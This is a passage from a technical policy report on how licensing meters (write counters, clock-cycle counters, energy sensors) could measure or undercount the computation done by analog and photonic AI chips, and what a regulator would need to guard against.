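Most ways of reducing the count need no tampering, and engineers already use them to save energy or prolong the life of the chip.

| Method | Access needed | Undercount factor |
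|---|---|---|
| Raise B from 1 to 1,000 | Choice of workload | 1,000 |
| Keep the model resident | A chip with enough arrays | No limit |
| Skip small weight updates | Choice of training method | About 1.9 in one simulated case |
| Collect updates in digital memory and write rarely | Control of the training software | 100 or more |
| Label loads as refreshes or calibration | Control of the firmware | No limit unless the exemption has one |

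The figure of 1.9 comes from *M2RU* (2025), which describes a design for small devices that keep learning after installation. Ignoring the smaller updates reduced the average number of writes per cell from 160,000 to 85,000. *Resistive Neural Hardware Accelerators* (2021) mentions a technique that makes writes about a hundred times less frequent.

Collecting updates can reduce writes even further. In *Analog Alchemy* (2024), digital memory adds up small changes until they are large enough to write to a phase-change cell. Training a small network this way took only about 12 write pulses per epoch (one pass through the training data), and the network learned better than with other update methods, possibly because fewer writes meant less noise. An owner would therefore lose little by writing rarely. A meter could also monitor the digital memory holding the pending updates, but an owner could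 keep those updates on the host computer instead.

False labels are easier to deal with. A true refresh writes back the values that were there before, so the meter could compare fingerprints and charge for any block that had changed. Calibration does change settings, so its exemption would again need a cap. (The manufacturer's calibration data could also help to enforce a licence.)

### Wear as a limit on writing

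Many memories wear out after a certain number of writes, so wear might limit weight loading without a counter. *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives typical endurance figures for four types of memory. The other columns apply these figures to the reference core at B = 1,000, again assuming that writing takes no time.

| Memory | Writes per cell | Operation until worn out | MACs until worn out |
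|---|---|---|---|
| Ferroelectric transistors (FeFET) | 10<sup>5</sup> | 10 seconds | 6.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Resistive (ReRAM) | 10<sup>7</sup> | 17 minutes | 6.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Magnetic (STT-MRAM) | 10<sup>15</sup> | 3,200 years | 6.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Static (SRAM) | 10<sup>16</sup> | 32,000 years | 6.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

Phase-change cells typically last 10<sup>7</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> writes, and flash cells usually last 10<sup>5</sup> or fewer. Heaters and field-tuned phase shifters have no obvious write limit, since changing a setting does not rearrange any material.

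For ReRAM, the limit looks severe at B = 1,000, where a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would wear out about 76 billion reference arrays. With a million vectors between loads, the number falls to 76 million, so the limit, like the meter, becomes weaker as more vectors are processed per load.

ReRAM's endurance is also very uncertain. Sabri and colleagues put it at 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup> writes, and *M2RU* at 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup>. A chip's lifetime also depends heavily on whether a small training update wears a cell as much as a full write. *PANTHER* (2019) describes a ReRAM training chip that would last about six years at 1,000 training runs a year. The estimate assumes that cells survive 10<sup>9</sup> full writes and that the average update changes a cell's conductance by only 5%, and so causes 5% of the wear. If every update counted as a full write, the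 chip would last about four months.

*Multiscale Co-Design Analysis of Energy, Latency, Area, and Accuracy* (2017) is less optimistic, estimating that a year of continuous training would take at least 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> pulses per cell. The best ReRAM cells had survived 10<sup>12</sup> full cycles, which the paper counts as two pulses each, so the requirement was 20 times higher than anything shown. Small pulses may do less damage, according to the paper, but nobody had tested this properly. Renaudineau and colleagues have since given four cells 1.5 million weak pulses each, with a full reset every 5,000, and the cells still responded. Their training runs needed about 1,000 pulses per cell or fewer, so the same array could repeat the task more than 1,500 times.

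A regulator would have trouble basing an allowance on wear, because cells on the same chip fail at different times and neural networks tolerate some failures. Sabri and colleagues used this tolerance, along with batching and a more even spread of writes, to make a simulated chip last 13.2 times as long as an earlier design. A limit based on the earlier design would have risen 13-fold through better scheduling alone. The limit would also have to cover the chip's whole life, since a new licence couldn't restore a worn-out cell.

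### Why reading causes little wear

Writing physically changes a cell. In ReRAM it builds or dissolves a conducting filament, in phase-change memory it melts or recrystallises the material, and in flash it forces charge through an insulating layer. Reading uses a weaker signal that should leave the cell almost unchanged. A finished model can therefore run for years on cells that would fail within minutes if the core kept rewriting them.

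Reads may still disturb the stored values. Renaudineau and colleagues read every cell about 45,000 times over 25 hours. A network loaded by a write-and-verify method lost nearly three percentage points of accuracy, while one trained with the team's weak pulses showed no steady decline. Conventionally written cells also drift within hours without being read, so the reads may not have caused all of the loss. An owner can usually correct drift by writing the weights again, because it is not permanent damage.

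*Security of neuromorphic computing* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) proposes using gradual changes of this kind to stop attackers from copying a model by studying its outputs. The scheme lets a ReRAM chip's accuracy fall for unauthorised users and controls the effect for legitimate ones. The same principle could in theory limit unlicensed inference.

Designers could also add a part that wears out with use. *Lemonade from Lemons* (2017) proposes this for security, using tiny mechanical switches. In one example, a phone owner who logs in up to 50 times a day for five years needs 91,250 uses, and the hardware fails soon afterwards, before an attacker can guess the password. Individual switches vary widely in how long they last, so the design uses many of them with redundant encoding to make the total number of uses predictable. In one application, the encoding cut the number of switches from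 4 billion to about 800,000.

The reference core would use up 91,250 passes in about 9 milliseconds, so such switches could limit how often a chip accepts a licence but not how often it multiplies. Transistor ageing has a more suitable timescale. Dabiri and Potkonjak (2009) designed a circuit that disables a licensed program after the permitted time, using transistors that slow down in proportion to how long the program has run. A similar circuit on an analog core could limit inference with resident weights, though it would measure hours of operation rather than MACs.

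## Counting control-clock cycles

Transistor ageing gives only a rough record of how long a chip has run. A counter on the control clock, the kind of meter Petrie chose for digital chips, gives a much finer one.

### Petrie's four reasons

Petrie gives four reasons for counting clock cycles instead of another metric:

1. Cycles are the closest proxy for the time a chip is in use, and time is a simple quantity to regulate.
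2. The immediate aim is to switch chips on or off, which doesn't require fine control over what they do.
3. Every AI chip can keep track of its clock cycles.
4. AI chips probably contain several clocks, and comparing them could reveal tampering.

None of these reasons depends on cycles measuring computation, but O'Gara and colleagues summarise the argument by describing cycles as an effective proxy for the number of operations in training. The two accounts are compatible on a digital chip, where each arithmetic unit performs a known maximum number of operations per cycle, so a count of cycles also limits the number of operations. In an analog core, the multiplication can run at a different speed from the control logic, so the control clock alone does not limit the number of operations.

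The claim that every chip has a clock to count holds up well on analog hardware. According to *LightMat-HP* (2026), most practical photonic systems are hybrids, because electronics still handles logic control, memory access and synchronisation more efficiently. The ADEPT design, for example, multiplies matrices with light and uses a digital chip for the other steps. A counter could run on any such system, but the amount of work done per cycle would differ from one system to another.

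The aim of simply turning the chip on or off also applies to analog and photonic cores. Petrie expects his mechanism to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because it does not have to recognise any particular workload. But the chip must stop when its allowance runs out. Halting the control logic might not stop a photonic core that keeps its weights without power, because the core would still multiply light sent in from outside by those weights. The halt would probably also have to disable the modulators or detectors.

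### Which clock limits the number of passes

An analog chip can have several clocks, and a licence could refer to any of them. The table describes what each one would limit.

| Clock | What it times | Does it limit passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Control clock | The digital logic that sequences the core | Only if every pass needs its own command |
| Sampling clock | The ADCs | Yes, if every pass ends in a conversion |
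| Symbol clock | Changes in the inputs that modulators put onto light | Yes, at most one new input vector per symbol in each stream of light |
| Secure real-time clock | The actual date and time | Only in combination with a known maximum pass rate |

A symbol is one setting of a modulator, and engineers give symbol rates in gigabaud (GBaud), or billions of symbols per second. Ning and colleagues note that if the weights stay fixed, an optical core's speed in theory depends only on how fast the inputs change. *Parallel convolution processing using an integrated photonic tensor core* (2020) describes a phase-change core that could operate at a bandwidth above 14 GHz, limited only by its modulators. The symbol clock is therefore the natural upper limit for a photonic core without feedback.

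In a memory array, the sampling clock often limits the number of passes per second. In ISAAC, 128 columns share a converter that takes 1.2 billion samples a second, so each array can make at most about 9.4 million passes a second, however fast the other circuits are. This limit does not apply to cores that add up several passes before converting.

The control clock limits passes only indirectly. The maximum number of passes per cycle is the number of commands the logic can issue per cycle multiplied by the number of passes each command starts. If each command starts a burst of a thousand passes, the maximum is a thousand times higher than if each starts one.

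Designers also have a reason to widen the gap between these clock rates. Ning and colleagues state that the power consumption of transistor circuits rises with the cube of the clock frequency, while that of photonic-electronic systems rises only in proportion. By that scaling, doubling the speed of the control logic takes eight times the power, compared with twice the power for doubling the optical rate. Future photonic chips may therefore do more work in each control cycle.

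### What a licence for 10<sup>15</sup> cycles covers

At 100 cycles per pass, Petrie's sample licence of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles (about 11.6 days at 1 GHz) covers 10<sup>13</sup> passes of the reference core, or about 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> MACs if the array is always full and never idle. If a pass took 10 cycles, the same licence would cover about 6.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> MACs in the same 11.6 days. A regulator who assumed 100 cycles per pass would undercount the faster core's MACs by a factor of 10.

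More generally,

MACs per cycle = R × C × A × V × u / n

where R and C are the rows and columns in use, A is the number of arrays working at once, V is the number of input vectors that each array processes at once, u is the share of time the core is busy, and n is the number of cycles from one pass to the next. A cycle counter measures none of these quantities. Multiplying its total by the largest value of R × C × A × V / n that the hardware allows gives the work the chip could have done, which is its available capacity. The work it actually did can be anywhere between zero and that figure.

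Petrie suggests recording used licences in eFuses, which a chip can blow only once, and estimates that tens or hundreds of unused bits might be available. A chip in constant use would need about 32 of the sample licences a year, so 100 fuses, at one per licence, would last about three years. To make them last longer, Petrie suggests increasing each licence's allowance. But on an analog core, a larger allowance would mean waiting longer to correct any mistake about the number of MACs per cycle, because the regulator can change the allowance only when it issues a new licence.

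### More wavelengths at once

Adding wavelengths can increase the work per cycle in two ways, which a certifier must distinguish. *A Mixed-Signal Photonic SRAM-based High-Speed Energy-Efficient Photonic Tensor Core* (2025) describes a design in which four wavelengths carry the four terms of a single product, as four rows of a memory array would. Counting the four MACs and then multiplying by the number of wavelengths would overstate the work fourfold.

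In other designs, each wavelength carries a separate input vector through the same weights, which increases V. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fully multiplexed photonic tensor computing*, describe a 4 by 4 chip called FieldCore that does this. It also sends light through the waveguide in two patterns, called modes, and splits each signal into subcarriers at different radio frequencies. With two groups of wavelengths, two modes and 50 subcarriers, the chip processed 200 streams of data at once. It recognised handwritten digits with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for a digital version.

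FieldCore could support up to 1,800 streams, but not all of them add to its speed, because the subcarriers share a fixed bandwidth. When the team increased the number of subcarriers from 1 to 100, it kept the total symbol rate at 50 GBaud and slowed each subcarrier in proportion. A certifier who multiplied the 1,800 streams by the full 50 GBaud would therefore overstate the work by a factor of up to 100.

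The projected maximum throughput is 69.12 trillion operations a second, which matches nine wavelength groups and two modes at 120 GBaud:

2 × (4 × 4) × 2 × 9 × 120 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 69.12 × 10<sup>12</sup>

Nine groups is also about as many as the tested band of wavelengths could hold. Each group needs four wavelengths, one per input, and precision levelled off once the wavelengths were more than about 1 nanometre apart. The band is 35 nanometres wide, so it fits about 36 wavelengths at that spacing.

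The experiments did not reach this throughput. The 120 GBaud figure comes from a simpler test circuit, and in the 200-stream tests a shared receiver read the outputs for different kernels (sets of weights), modes and wavelength groups one after another. Reading them all at once would take 16 receivers for the setup tested and 72 for the projected one, so an owner couldn't add wavelengths through software alone. But the experiment's light came from a separate source. If a product used the same arrangement, an owner with access to the board might add wavelengths that the certifier had not seen. The count could then be too low by a factor of up to the number of wavelength groups the chip can read divided by the number the certifier counted.

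More wavelengths may be possible. CGTN reported on a paper in *eLight* whose title claims 100-wavelength multiplexing. If each wavelength carried its own vector, a core could do up to 100 times as much work per symbol as with one wavelength.

### Faster symbols, more arrays and circuits without clocks

Kovaios, Roumpos and colleagues (2026), in *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core*, ran a small chip at several symbol rates. The chip has four wavelength channels and two inputs, so it performs eight MACs per symbol. It sorted iris flowers into species, a standard test, with 93.3% accuracy at rates from 10 to 30 GBaud per channel and 83.3% at 60 GBaud. The advertised speed of 0.96 trillion operations a second corresponds to 60 GBaud, the fastest and least accurate setting.

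If the control clock stayed the same, an owner could triple the work per cycle on this task with no loss of accuracy, or increase it sixfold with some loss. The loss may be less certain than it looks, because both accuracy figures would fit a test on only 30 flowers, where they would differ by three flowers.

Converters make high speeds harder to reach. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) notes that modulator bandwidth can exceed 100 GHz, but considers converters at 1 and 10 billion samples a second. At the higher rate, the photodetectors must supply a signal of about 75 microamperes instead of 20, because the amplifiers pick up more noise. Faster ADCs also tend to be larger. An owner might get more speed from a chip with spare converter capacity, but would otherwise need different hardware.

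The next table compares the work per cycle of four designs, assuming each has a 1 GHz control clock. The ADEPT row uses figures from *Photonics for Sustainable Computing* (2024), which compares one 128 by 128 photonic core at 10 GHz with ten electronic arrays of the same size at 1 GHz.

| Design | MACs per pass or symbol | Passes or symbols per cycle | MACs per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference core | 65,536 | 0.01 | 655 |
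| Four-wavelength chip | 8 | 10 to 60 | 80 to 480 |
| FieldCore, as projected | 288 | 120 | 34,560 |
| ADEPT | 16,384 | 10 | 163,840 |

The highest number of MACs per cycle is about 2,000 times the lowest, so a regulator would have to set the number separately for each product.

Adding arrays under the same controller has a similar effect. A counter on a clock shared by all of ISAAC's 16,128 arrays would record the same total whether one array was working or all of them. Photonic designers are also adding cores. Yu, Wan and colleagues describe a processor that combines several wavelengths with several separate photonic cores, which can run different instructions on different data. The regulator can avoid an undercount by counting the arrays on a chip and charging for all of them, but this overcharges an owner who can keep only a few busy.

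Some optical circuits calculate without a clock. *Single-chip photonic deep neural network for instantaneous image classification* (2021) contrasts "clock-less" processing of optical data with ordinary processors, whose clock frequency generally limits their speed. The Microsoft machine that settles to an answer also works without a clock.

*Monolithically integrated asynchronous optical recurrent accelerator* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that needs no clock for calculations that normally repeat in a timed loop. A conventional optical processor would run the steps one after another and would need fast converters to keep pace. This chip gives each step its own wavelength. A photodetector at the end of one step drives a modulator for the next, so the calculation passes from wavelength to wavelength until the signals settle. Each DAC only has to hold one value, and each ADC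 takes one reading after everything earlier in the chain has arrived.

A cycle counter on such a chip would record how long the controller waited, which depends on the delays in the optical paths and is a poor measure of the number of steps. But each step needs its own wavelength and relay circuit, so the chip's layout limits how many steps can take place before a reading. A certifier could multiply that limit by the MACs in each step.

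### Paying for idle time

One objection to counting cycles is that idle cycles also use up the owner's allowance. If the reference core is busy 40% of the time, the sample licence covers about 2.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> MACs, and each MAC uses 2.5 times as much of the allowance as it would on a core that never idles.

Idle time may be a particular problem for photonic cores because they can process data faster than the electronics can supply it. *LightMat-HP* describes ADEPT's performance gains as sensitive to delays in electronic control and memory access. Other recent designs depend on carefully arranged electronic pipelines to keep up with the optics. An owner can reduce these delays with better software, but probably cannot remove them.

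A capacity licence is supposed to count idle time, because it gives the owner a working chip for a certain period, used or not, much like a lease on a workshop. This fits Petrie's purpose well. A smuggled chip should stop working after a few days even if it has done little computation, and a regulator can cut off an owner by refusing the next licence.

The reply is weaker if the licence is meant to limit a training run. If an allowance is large enough for an owner whose cores are busy 40% of the time to finish a permitted run, an owner whose cores are never idle could use it to do 2.5 times as much training. A cycle meter can enforce a ceiling on training only if the allowance is so small that ordinary users run out of cycles well below that ceiling.

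For a capacity licence, it is safer to count a clock that runs whenever the chip has power. Chips often switch off the clock to idle circuits to save power, and counting only the cycles that get through might seem fairer. But this would require proof that the analog part had stopped too, since a slow optical calculation could continue while the control logic waited. Owners could not save their allowance by switching the chip off partway through a licence, because Petrie's design then cancels whatever remains.

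### Slowed clocks and independent oscillators

A cycle count measures time accurately only if the clock runs at the expected speed. If an owner halves the control clock's frequency, the sample licence lasts about 23 days instead of 11.6. When the whole core slows down with the clock, the licence lasts longer but the owner gets no additional work from it. Ordinary power saving can also slow the clock, so a slow clock is not evidence of cheating.

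The owner can do uncounted work by slowing the control clock, if the multiplication keeps its speed. Suppose the reference core's logic needs 10 of its 100 cycles to issue commands and spends the other 90 waiting for currents to settle. If the control clock ran ten times slower, 10 cycles would take 100 nanoseconds, the same time that 100 cycles took before. The core could still make 10 million passes a second, but the meter would record a tenth as many cycles. A photonic core with a separate symbol clock has the same weakness. Slowing its control clock by some factor reduces the count by the same factor, as long as the logic can still keep up.

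The access needed to do this depends on where the clock comes from. If firmware sets the frequency, signed firmware can restrict it to an approved range. If the chip is timed by an oscillator on the board, an owner who can modify the board may be able to supply a different signal.

Petrie's proposed comparison of several clocks would help only if the clocks are independent. If a chip derives its control, sampling and symbol clocks from the same external oscillator, slowing that oscillator would slow all three and leave the ratios between them unchanged. To detect this, the chip needs at least one oscillator inside the package that doesn't follow the external signal.

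Simple on-chip oscillators also speed up or slow down with temperature and supply voltage, so the check has to tolerate some mismatch. If it accepts a control clock that runs up to 5% slow, the undercount factor from slowing is at most about 1.05, and at a tolerance of 20% it is at most 1.25. Two oscillators that respond differently to heat and voltage would make it harder for an owner to slow both by the same amount.

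The additional clocks on an analog chip provide one useful check. If the certifier assumed 10 symbols per control cycle and the chip later runs at 60, comparing the symbol clock with the control clock would reveal the change, even if the control clock's frequency were correct. The meter could then charge six times as much per control cycle instead of treating the change as tampering.

Petrie argues that a failed check must have a destructive consequence, such as cancelling the remaining allowance. If each chip wrongly failed the check once in ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have nearly three failures a day. The owner would lose an average of 5.8 days of use for each failure at a random point in the sample licence. O'Gara and colleagues raise a similar concern about false alerts from other tamper-detection systems in large clusters. A regulator would need a quick way to replace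 cancelled licences, with a limit on how often the same chip could receive one.

If the purpose is to license time, a secure real-time clock may suit an analog core better than a cycle counter. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using such a clock to make licences expire, so that owners can't stockpile them. Slowing the control clock would not extend such a licence. The real-time clock would need protection too, and O'Gara and colleagues call for research into attacks that change its speed through the environment or the power supply. It would probably need a battery inside the protected enclosure to keep time while the chip is off, when, unlike a cycle counter, it would continue to run down the licence.

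## Measuring energy draw

A clock runs at the same rate whether a core is busy or idle, but a core usually draws more power while it works. An energy meter would therefore record less use during idle time than a cycle counter does. It would add up the core's power over time to give a total in joules, which the regulator would convert to MACs at a fixed rate. The fixed rate is the weak point, because most of an analog core's energy goes into the circuits around the multiplication, and the energy per MAC depends on how the owner uses those circuits.

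### Where the energy goes

The energy of a run that lasts for a time t is roughly

E = (P<sub>static</sub> + P<sub>laser</sub>) × t + N<sub>DAC</sub>e<sub>DAC</sub> + N<sub>ADC</sub>e<sub>ADC</sub> + N<sub>write</sub>e<sub>write</sub> + N<sub>MAC</sub>e<sub>array</sub> + E<sub>digital</sub>

where each P is a power, each N is a number of events and each e is the average energy of one event.

| Term | Main sources | What it follows |
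|---|---|---|
| Static power | Leakage, heaters | Time |
| Laser power | The light source (photonic cores only) | Time, at a level set by optical losses and precision |
| DAC conversions | Row drivers or modulators | Input values applied |
| ADC conversions | Column read-out | Columns read |
| Weight writing | Programming pulses | Cells rewritten |
| Array | Currents through the cells (memory arrays only) | MACs, but less for small inputs and weights |
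| Digital processing | Accumulation, memory, steps between layers | Partial results and data moved |

Only the array term follows the number of MACs directly, and it is small. In Farias and Kung's simulations of six language models on memory arrays, the arrays used only 3% to 10% of the energy before the weights were rearranged.

Static power raises the energy per MAC on a core that is often idle. If half of the reference core's 13.1 milliwatts is static and the core is busy 40% of the time, it draws about 9.2 milliwatts on average and uses 35 femtojoules per MAC instead of 20. A fully busy core would perform 1.75 times as many MACs per joule. Under a cycle meter, it would perform 2.5 times as many MACs per counted cycle.

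Speed also affects the energy per MAC. In *Optical Transformers*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023) estimate the energy that a large optical machine would need to run language models, assuming that holding each weight in place takes 5.6 microwatts. At their planned 10 billion passes a second, this adds 0.56 femtojoules to each MAC. At the reference core's 10 million passes a second, it would add 560 femtojoules, 28 times the core's whole assumed energy per MAC.

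### The converters' share

Published figures for the share of energy that converters use vary widely, partly because they describe different designs.

| Design | Conditions | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Recent analog in-memory chips (Kavishwar and Shanbhag) | Highest among the chips compared | ADCs, up to 60% |
| Resistive-memory system (Li and colleagues, 2015, as cited by Farias and Kung) | Mixed analog and digital tasks | ADCs, up to 85% |
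| MobileBERT, a compact language model (Farias and Kung) | Simulated, one weight bit per column | ADCs, 87% |
| BERT with 90% of its weights pruned (Farias and Kung) | Simulated, weights sorted by size | ADCs, 8% |

The breakdown that Negi and colleagues cite puts ADCs at 58%, near the top of the range for recent chips. For ISAAC, *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) attributes roughly half of a tile's energy to all the peripheral circuits, with ADCs using the most. The review treats this as an order-of-magnitude guide because the share depends on precision and how the chip reads its columns.

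Where ADCs use most of the energy, an energy meter may largely repeat a conversion meter. Sorting MobileBERT's weights cut its ADC energy by 77% and its total energy by 64%. If a regulator had set the charges using the unsorted network, an owner who sorted the weights would get about 4.3 times the work charged under a conversion meter and 2.8 times under an energy meter. (This assumes that every conversion uses the same energy.)

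The conversion and energy meters diverge once a design has removed most of its conversions. On the pruned version of BERT, sorting reduced ADC energy by 89% but total energy by only 35%, because the drivers and DACs used slightly more energy than before. They then accounted for 89% of the remaining energy. A conversion meter would undercount by a factor of about 9.5, and an energy meter by about 1.5. The energy meter therefore adds the most information on designs that convert rarely, where a conversion meter is least reliable.

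Andrulis and colleagues report that RAELLA's speculative slicing similarly reduces ADC energy but increases the energy used by the arrays, DACs and input buffers, so total energy falls by less than ADC energy does.

The input side appears to dominate energy use in photonic cores. Zhu, Ning and colleagues simulated three designs in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026): a mesh of interferometers, a microring weight bank and a crossbar that modulates both inputs and weights at high speed. Each system had eight 8-by-8 cores, with 12 wavelengths, 8-bit precision and a 5 GHz clock. They broke down the energy use into modulation, detection, laser light, data conversion and memory.

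Across variations in core size, wavelengths, precision and frequency on a single core, DACs and optical modulation consistently used the most energy, ahead of the laser and data movement. An energy meter on such a core would therefore track the number of DAC samples more closely than the number of ADC samples, and the DAC count is the weaker of the two limits on MACs. The small cores probably exaggerate the effect, since each modulated input takes part in only eight products per core, compared with 256 on the reference core.

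The simulation also compared an ordinary layer, which has fixed weights, with part of the attention step, where both inputs to the multiplication change. Each task had the same number of MACs, about 2.1 million. Zhu and colleagues found that conversion, data movement and control added more overhead to attention. An energy meter could therefore record more use for attention than for an ordinary layer with the same number of MACs.

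### Lower precision

Engineers use two rules of thumb for how converter energy grows with resolution. In the first, which Zhu and colleagues use, energy per conversion doubles with each additional bit. The second, which Kavishwar and Shanbhag also state, applies when random noise limits the converter. Reducing noise takes a lot of energy, so each additional bit roughly quadruples the energy per conversion.

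The next table applies both rules to a core whose ADCs use 60% of its energy, assuming that nothing else changes.

| Bits removed from each conversion | Energy per pass if each bit doubles ADC energy | Energy per pass if each bit quadruples it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 70% | 55% |
| 2 | 55% | 44% |
| 3 | 48% | 41% |

Removing two or three bits is enough to halve the energy per pass. On the reference core, 10<sup>10</sup> passes take 1,000 seconds and about 13 joules, and perform 6.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> MACs. At half the energy per pass, the same 13 joules would power 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> passes and 1.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> MACs, an undercount factor of 2 unless the licence gives less weight to low-precision products. Lowering ADC resolution alone can never gain this owner more than a factor of 2.5, because the ADCs use only 60% of the energy. If they used 85%, the limit would be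 about 6.7.

The loss of quality may be small enough for many owners to accept. Anderson and colleagues tested how precision affects a simulated optical language model with about 124 million parameters. With inputs of about 5 bits, reducing the outputs from 8 bits to 6 raised the model's error score from 3.003 to 3.034. Reducing them to 5 bits raised it to 3.397. An owner could therefore remove two bits from this model's outputs with little harm, but probably not three.

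Lowering the supply voltage also reduces the energy used by the digital circuits. The energy of each switching event is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a 10% reduction saves 19%. With that reduction, an owner who controlled the voltage and kept the circuits working correctly could get up to about 1.23 times as many switching events from the same energy. Signed firmware could restrict the voltage only if the chip generates or checks it internally.

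### Wider networks and fainter light

A network's shape also affects its energy per MAC. Anderson and colleagues consider n input vectors, each with d values, multiplied by a weight matrix with d rows and k columns. This takes n × d × k MACs. If the weights are already in place, the machine has to load n × d input values and detect n × k outputs. Dividing the energy by the number of MACs gives

energy per MAC = e<sub>load</sub>/k + e<sub>detect</sub>/d + e<sub>optical</sub>

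Loading includes reading memory, converting and modulating, while detection includes amplifying, converting and writing the result to memory. Doubling the width of a square matrix halves the first two terms. The saving is smaller on arrays of fixed size, because a matrix wider than one array needs more conversions per output.

The optical term can fall too. Photons arrive at random, so a detector that receives an average of P photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of √P. With 10,000 photons the ratio is 100, however many products are in the sum they carry. In simulations, Anderson and colleagues found that their models needed a nearly constant number of photons for each sum, so doubling the width roughly halved the light needed per MAC.

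In experiments, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022, *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication*) recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy using about 3.1 detected photons per multiplication, and with about 90% accuracy using 0.66 photons, or 2.5 × 10<sup>−19</sup> joules. *Quantum-limited stochastic optical neural networks operating at a few quanta per activation* reports an experimental accuracy of 98% with 0.038 photons per MAC, after training that accounted for the randomness of the light.

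At 0.66 photons per MAC, all the light detected during the reference core's 10<sup>10</sup> passes would total about 0.16 millijoules, or 1/80,000 of the 13 joules. These figures exclude the electronics and the losses in making and guiding the light, so they don't measure a chip's electricity use. They do show that there is no useful physical minimum energy per MAC on which a regulator could base a charge. A column with 256 rows can add at most 256 products per conversion, but the number of products per joule has no comparable limit.

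Anderson and colleagues estimate that their proposed machine would use about as much energy as digital hardware on small models, but 140 times less than an Nvidia A100 on a model with 530 billion parameters. A charge based on small models could therefore undercount the largest models, which matter most, by a factor of about 100. The machine does not exist, and building one that is fast, large and efficient at once remains an open problem. Attention would also reduce the savings, because it uses a lot of energy for little computation.

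Redesigning the core offers less speculative savings. *Toward Lifelong-Sustainable Electronic-Photonic AI Systems via Extreme Efficiency, Reconfigurability, and Robustness* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a photonic design called SCATTER that turns off unused components and redirects their light to active ones. Together with more efficient components, this reduced power 12.4-fold. The regulator could set a new charge for the new components, but the saving from turning off unused ones also depends on which weights the owner's network has pruned.

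Another design, CHORD, sends data through passive optical layers and then a small programmable core. In simulation, it used 194 times less energy than a digital network on an Nvidia GPU. The passive layers do most of the computation without drawing electrical power, so an energy meter would record little more than the energy used by the electronics around them.

### Sensors on the board

Digital AI chips already have power sensors, and the sensors' problems would probably recur on analog hardware. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs of over 25 models. They ran a program that switched each GPU between high and low power draw at controlled intervals, and studied the readings from Nvidia's monitoring tool, nvidia-smi. For the cards in their laboratory, they also compared these readings with those from an external meter.

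On most modern cards, the current flows through small resistors on the circuit board, and a separate chip measures the voltage across them. The readings were usually within 5% of the external meter's, and each card's percentage error was nearly constant. A sensor that always reads 5% low undercounts by a factor of only about 1.05.

Gaps in sampling were a bigger problem. The A100 reports average power over only 25 milliseconds of every 100. The H100's instantaneous reading has the same gap, but the chip also offers an average over a full second. The same program on an A100 could appear to draw anywhere from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which part of its activity the sensor sampled. For a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the standard deviation of the error reached 30%.

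During a gap of 75 milliseconds, the reference core would make 750,000 passes. Missing them would matter little if the work were steady, and if its timing were unrelated to the gaps, the errors would tend to average out over a long run. But if all the work fell into the gaps, the meter would record only idle power. If the core drew ten times as much power when busy as when idle, it would then use 7.75 times as much energy as the meter recorded. Users of these GPUs cannot choose when the sampling window opens, so it would be hard to cause this undercount deliberately, but a licence meter should measure continuously instead of relying on that difficulty.

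Overclocking enthusiasts have tampered with the resistors on GPU boards to get past power limits. A sensor inside the package would be much harder to tamper with, but it would have to cover every supply. Some GPUs draw power through both cables and the slot in the host computer, and the external meter that Yang and colleagues used missed up to 10 watts from one of the slot's supply lines. An analog core might have other supplies for its converters and for writing weights.

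Even a perfect sensor would leave the larger error in place. In Farias and Kung's simulations, the energy per MAC ranges from 0.44 to 16.3 picojoules, a factor of 37. Pruning may account for some of this range, but MobileBERT used over five times as much energy per MAC as GPT-2 Medium even though neither was pruned or sorted. (The reference core's 20 femtojoules, or 0.02 picojoules, is far below all of these figures, so its 13 joules could be thousands of joules on real hardware.)

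### Lasers and cooling

A photonic core's laser may be outside the package and have its own power supply. Leaving the laser out of the measurement is harmless if its contribution is fixed, because the regulator can set the charge for the remaining energy. The omission matters when an owner can use more laser light to reduce the energy the meter records.

An owner could do this by using a brighter external laser to reduce the effect of noise. If the randomness of the light limits precision, four times as much light improves the signal-to-noise ratio as much as averaging four passes does. The owner could then make one pass instead of four, with about a quarter of the conversions, and the meter would not measure the additional laser power. The undercount factor would approach 4 if the charge were based on four passes and the detectors could handle the brighter light. A small detector inside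 the package could reveal the change by measuring the incoming light.

Including the laser's electricity would cause a different problem, because the measurement would depend on the laser's efficiency. Zhu and colleagues calculate the laser's electrical power by dividing the optical power needed by that efficiency. If an owner replaces a laser that turns 10% of its electricity into light with one that turns 20%, the laser's energy use halves while the computation stays the same. It is therefore better to measure the laser's optical power than its electrical power.

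In one respect, an energy meter is less vulnerable to external lasers than a cycle counter is. If an owner adds wavelengths to process more input vectors at once, the core draws more energy because it has to modulate and digitise more data, even though the control clock runs at the same speed.

Cooling is usually outside the chip as well. Data-centre GPU cards rely on airflow from their surroundings, so Yang and colleagues had to add a 24-watt fan to their test bench. A meter on the chip would not count such fans, which is appropriate because their power depends on the building as much as on the workload. Temperature can still affect the chip's own energy use. For example, the heaters that tune microrings presumably draw different amounts of power in cold and warm rooms.

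### Metering a whole facility

Electricity meters at a data centre are much harder to evade by altering chips. Ansari thinks they can already be used for coarse detection of large computing clusters, because AI training draws high power for long periods. Training the language model BLOOM, for example, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Inspectors could also use infrared images to look for undeclared data centres.

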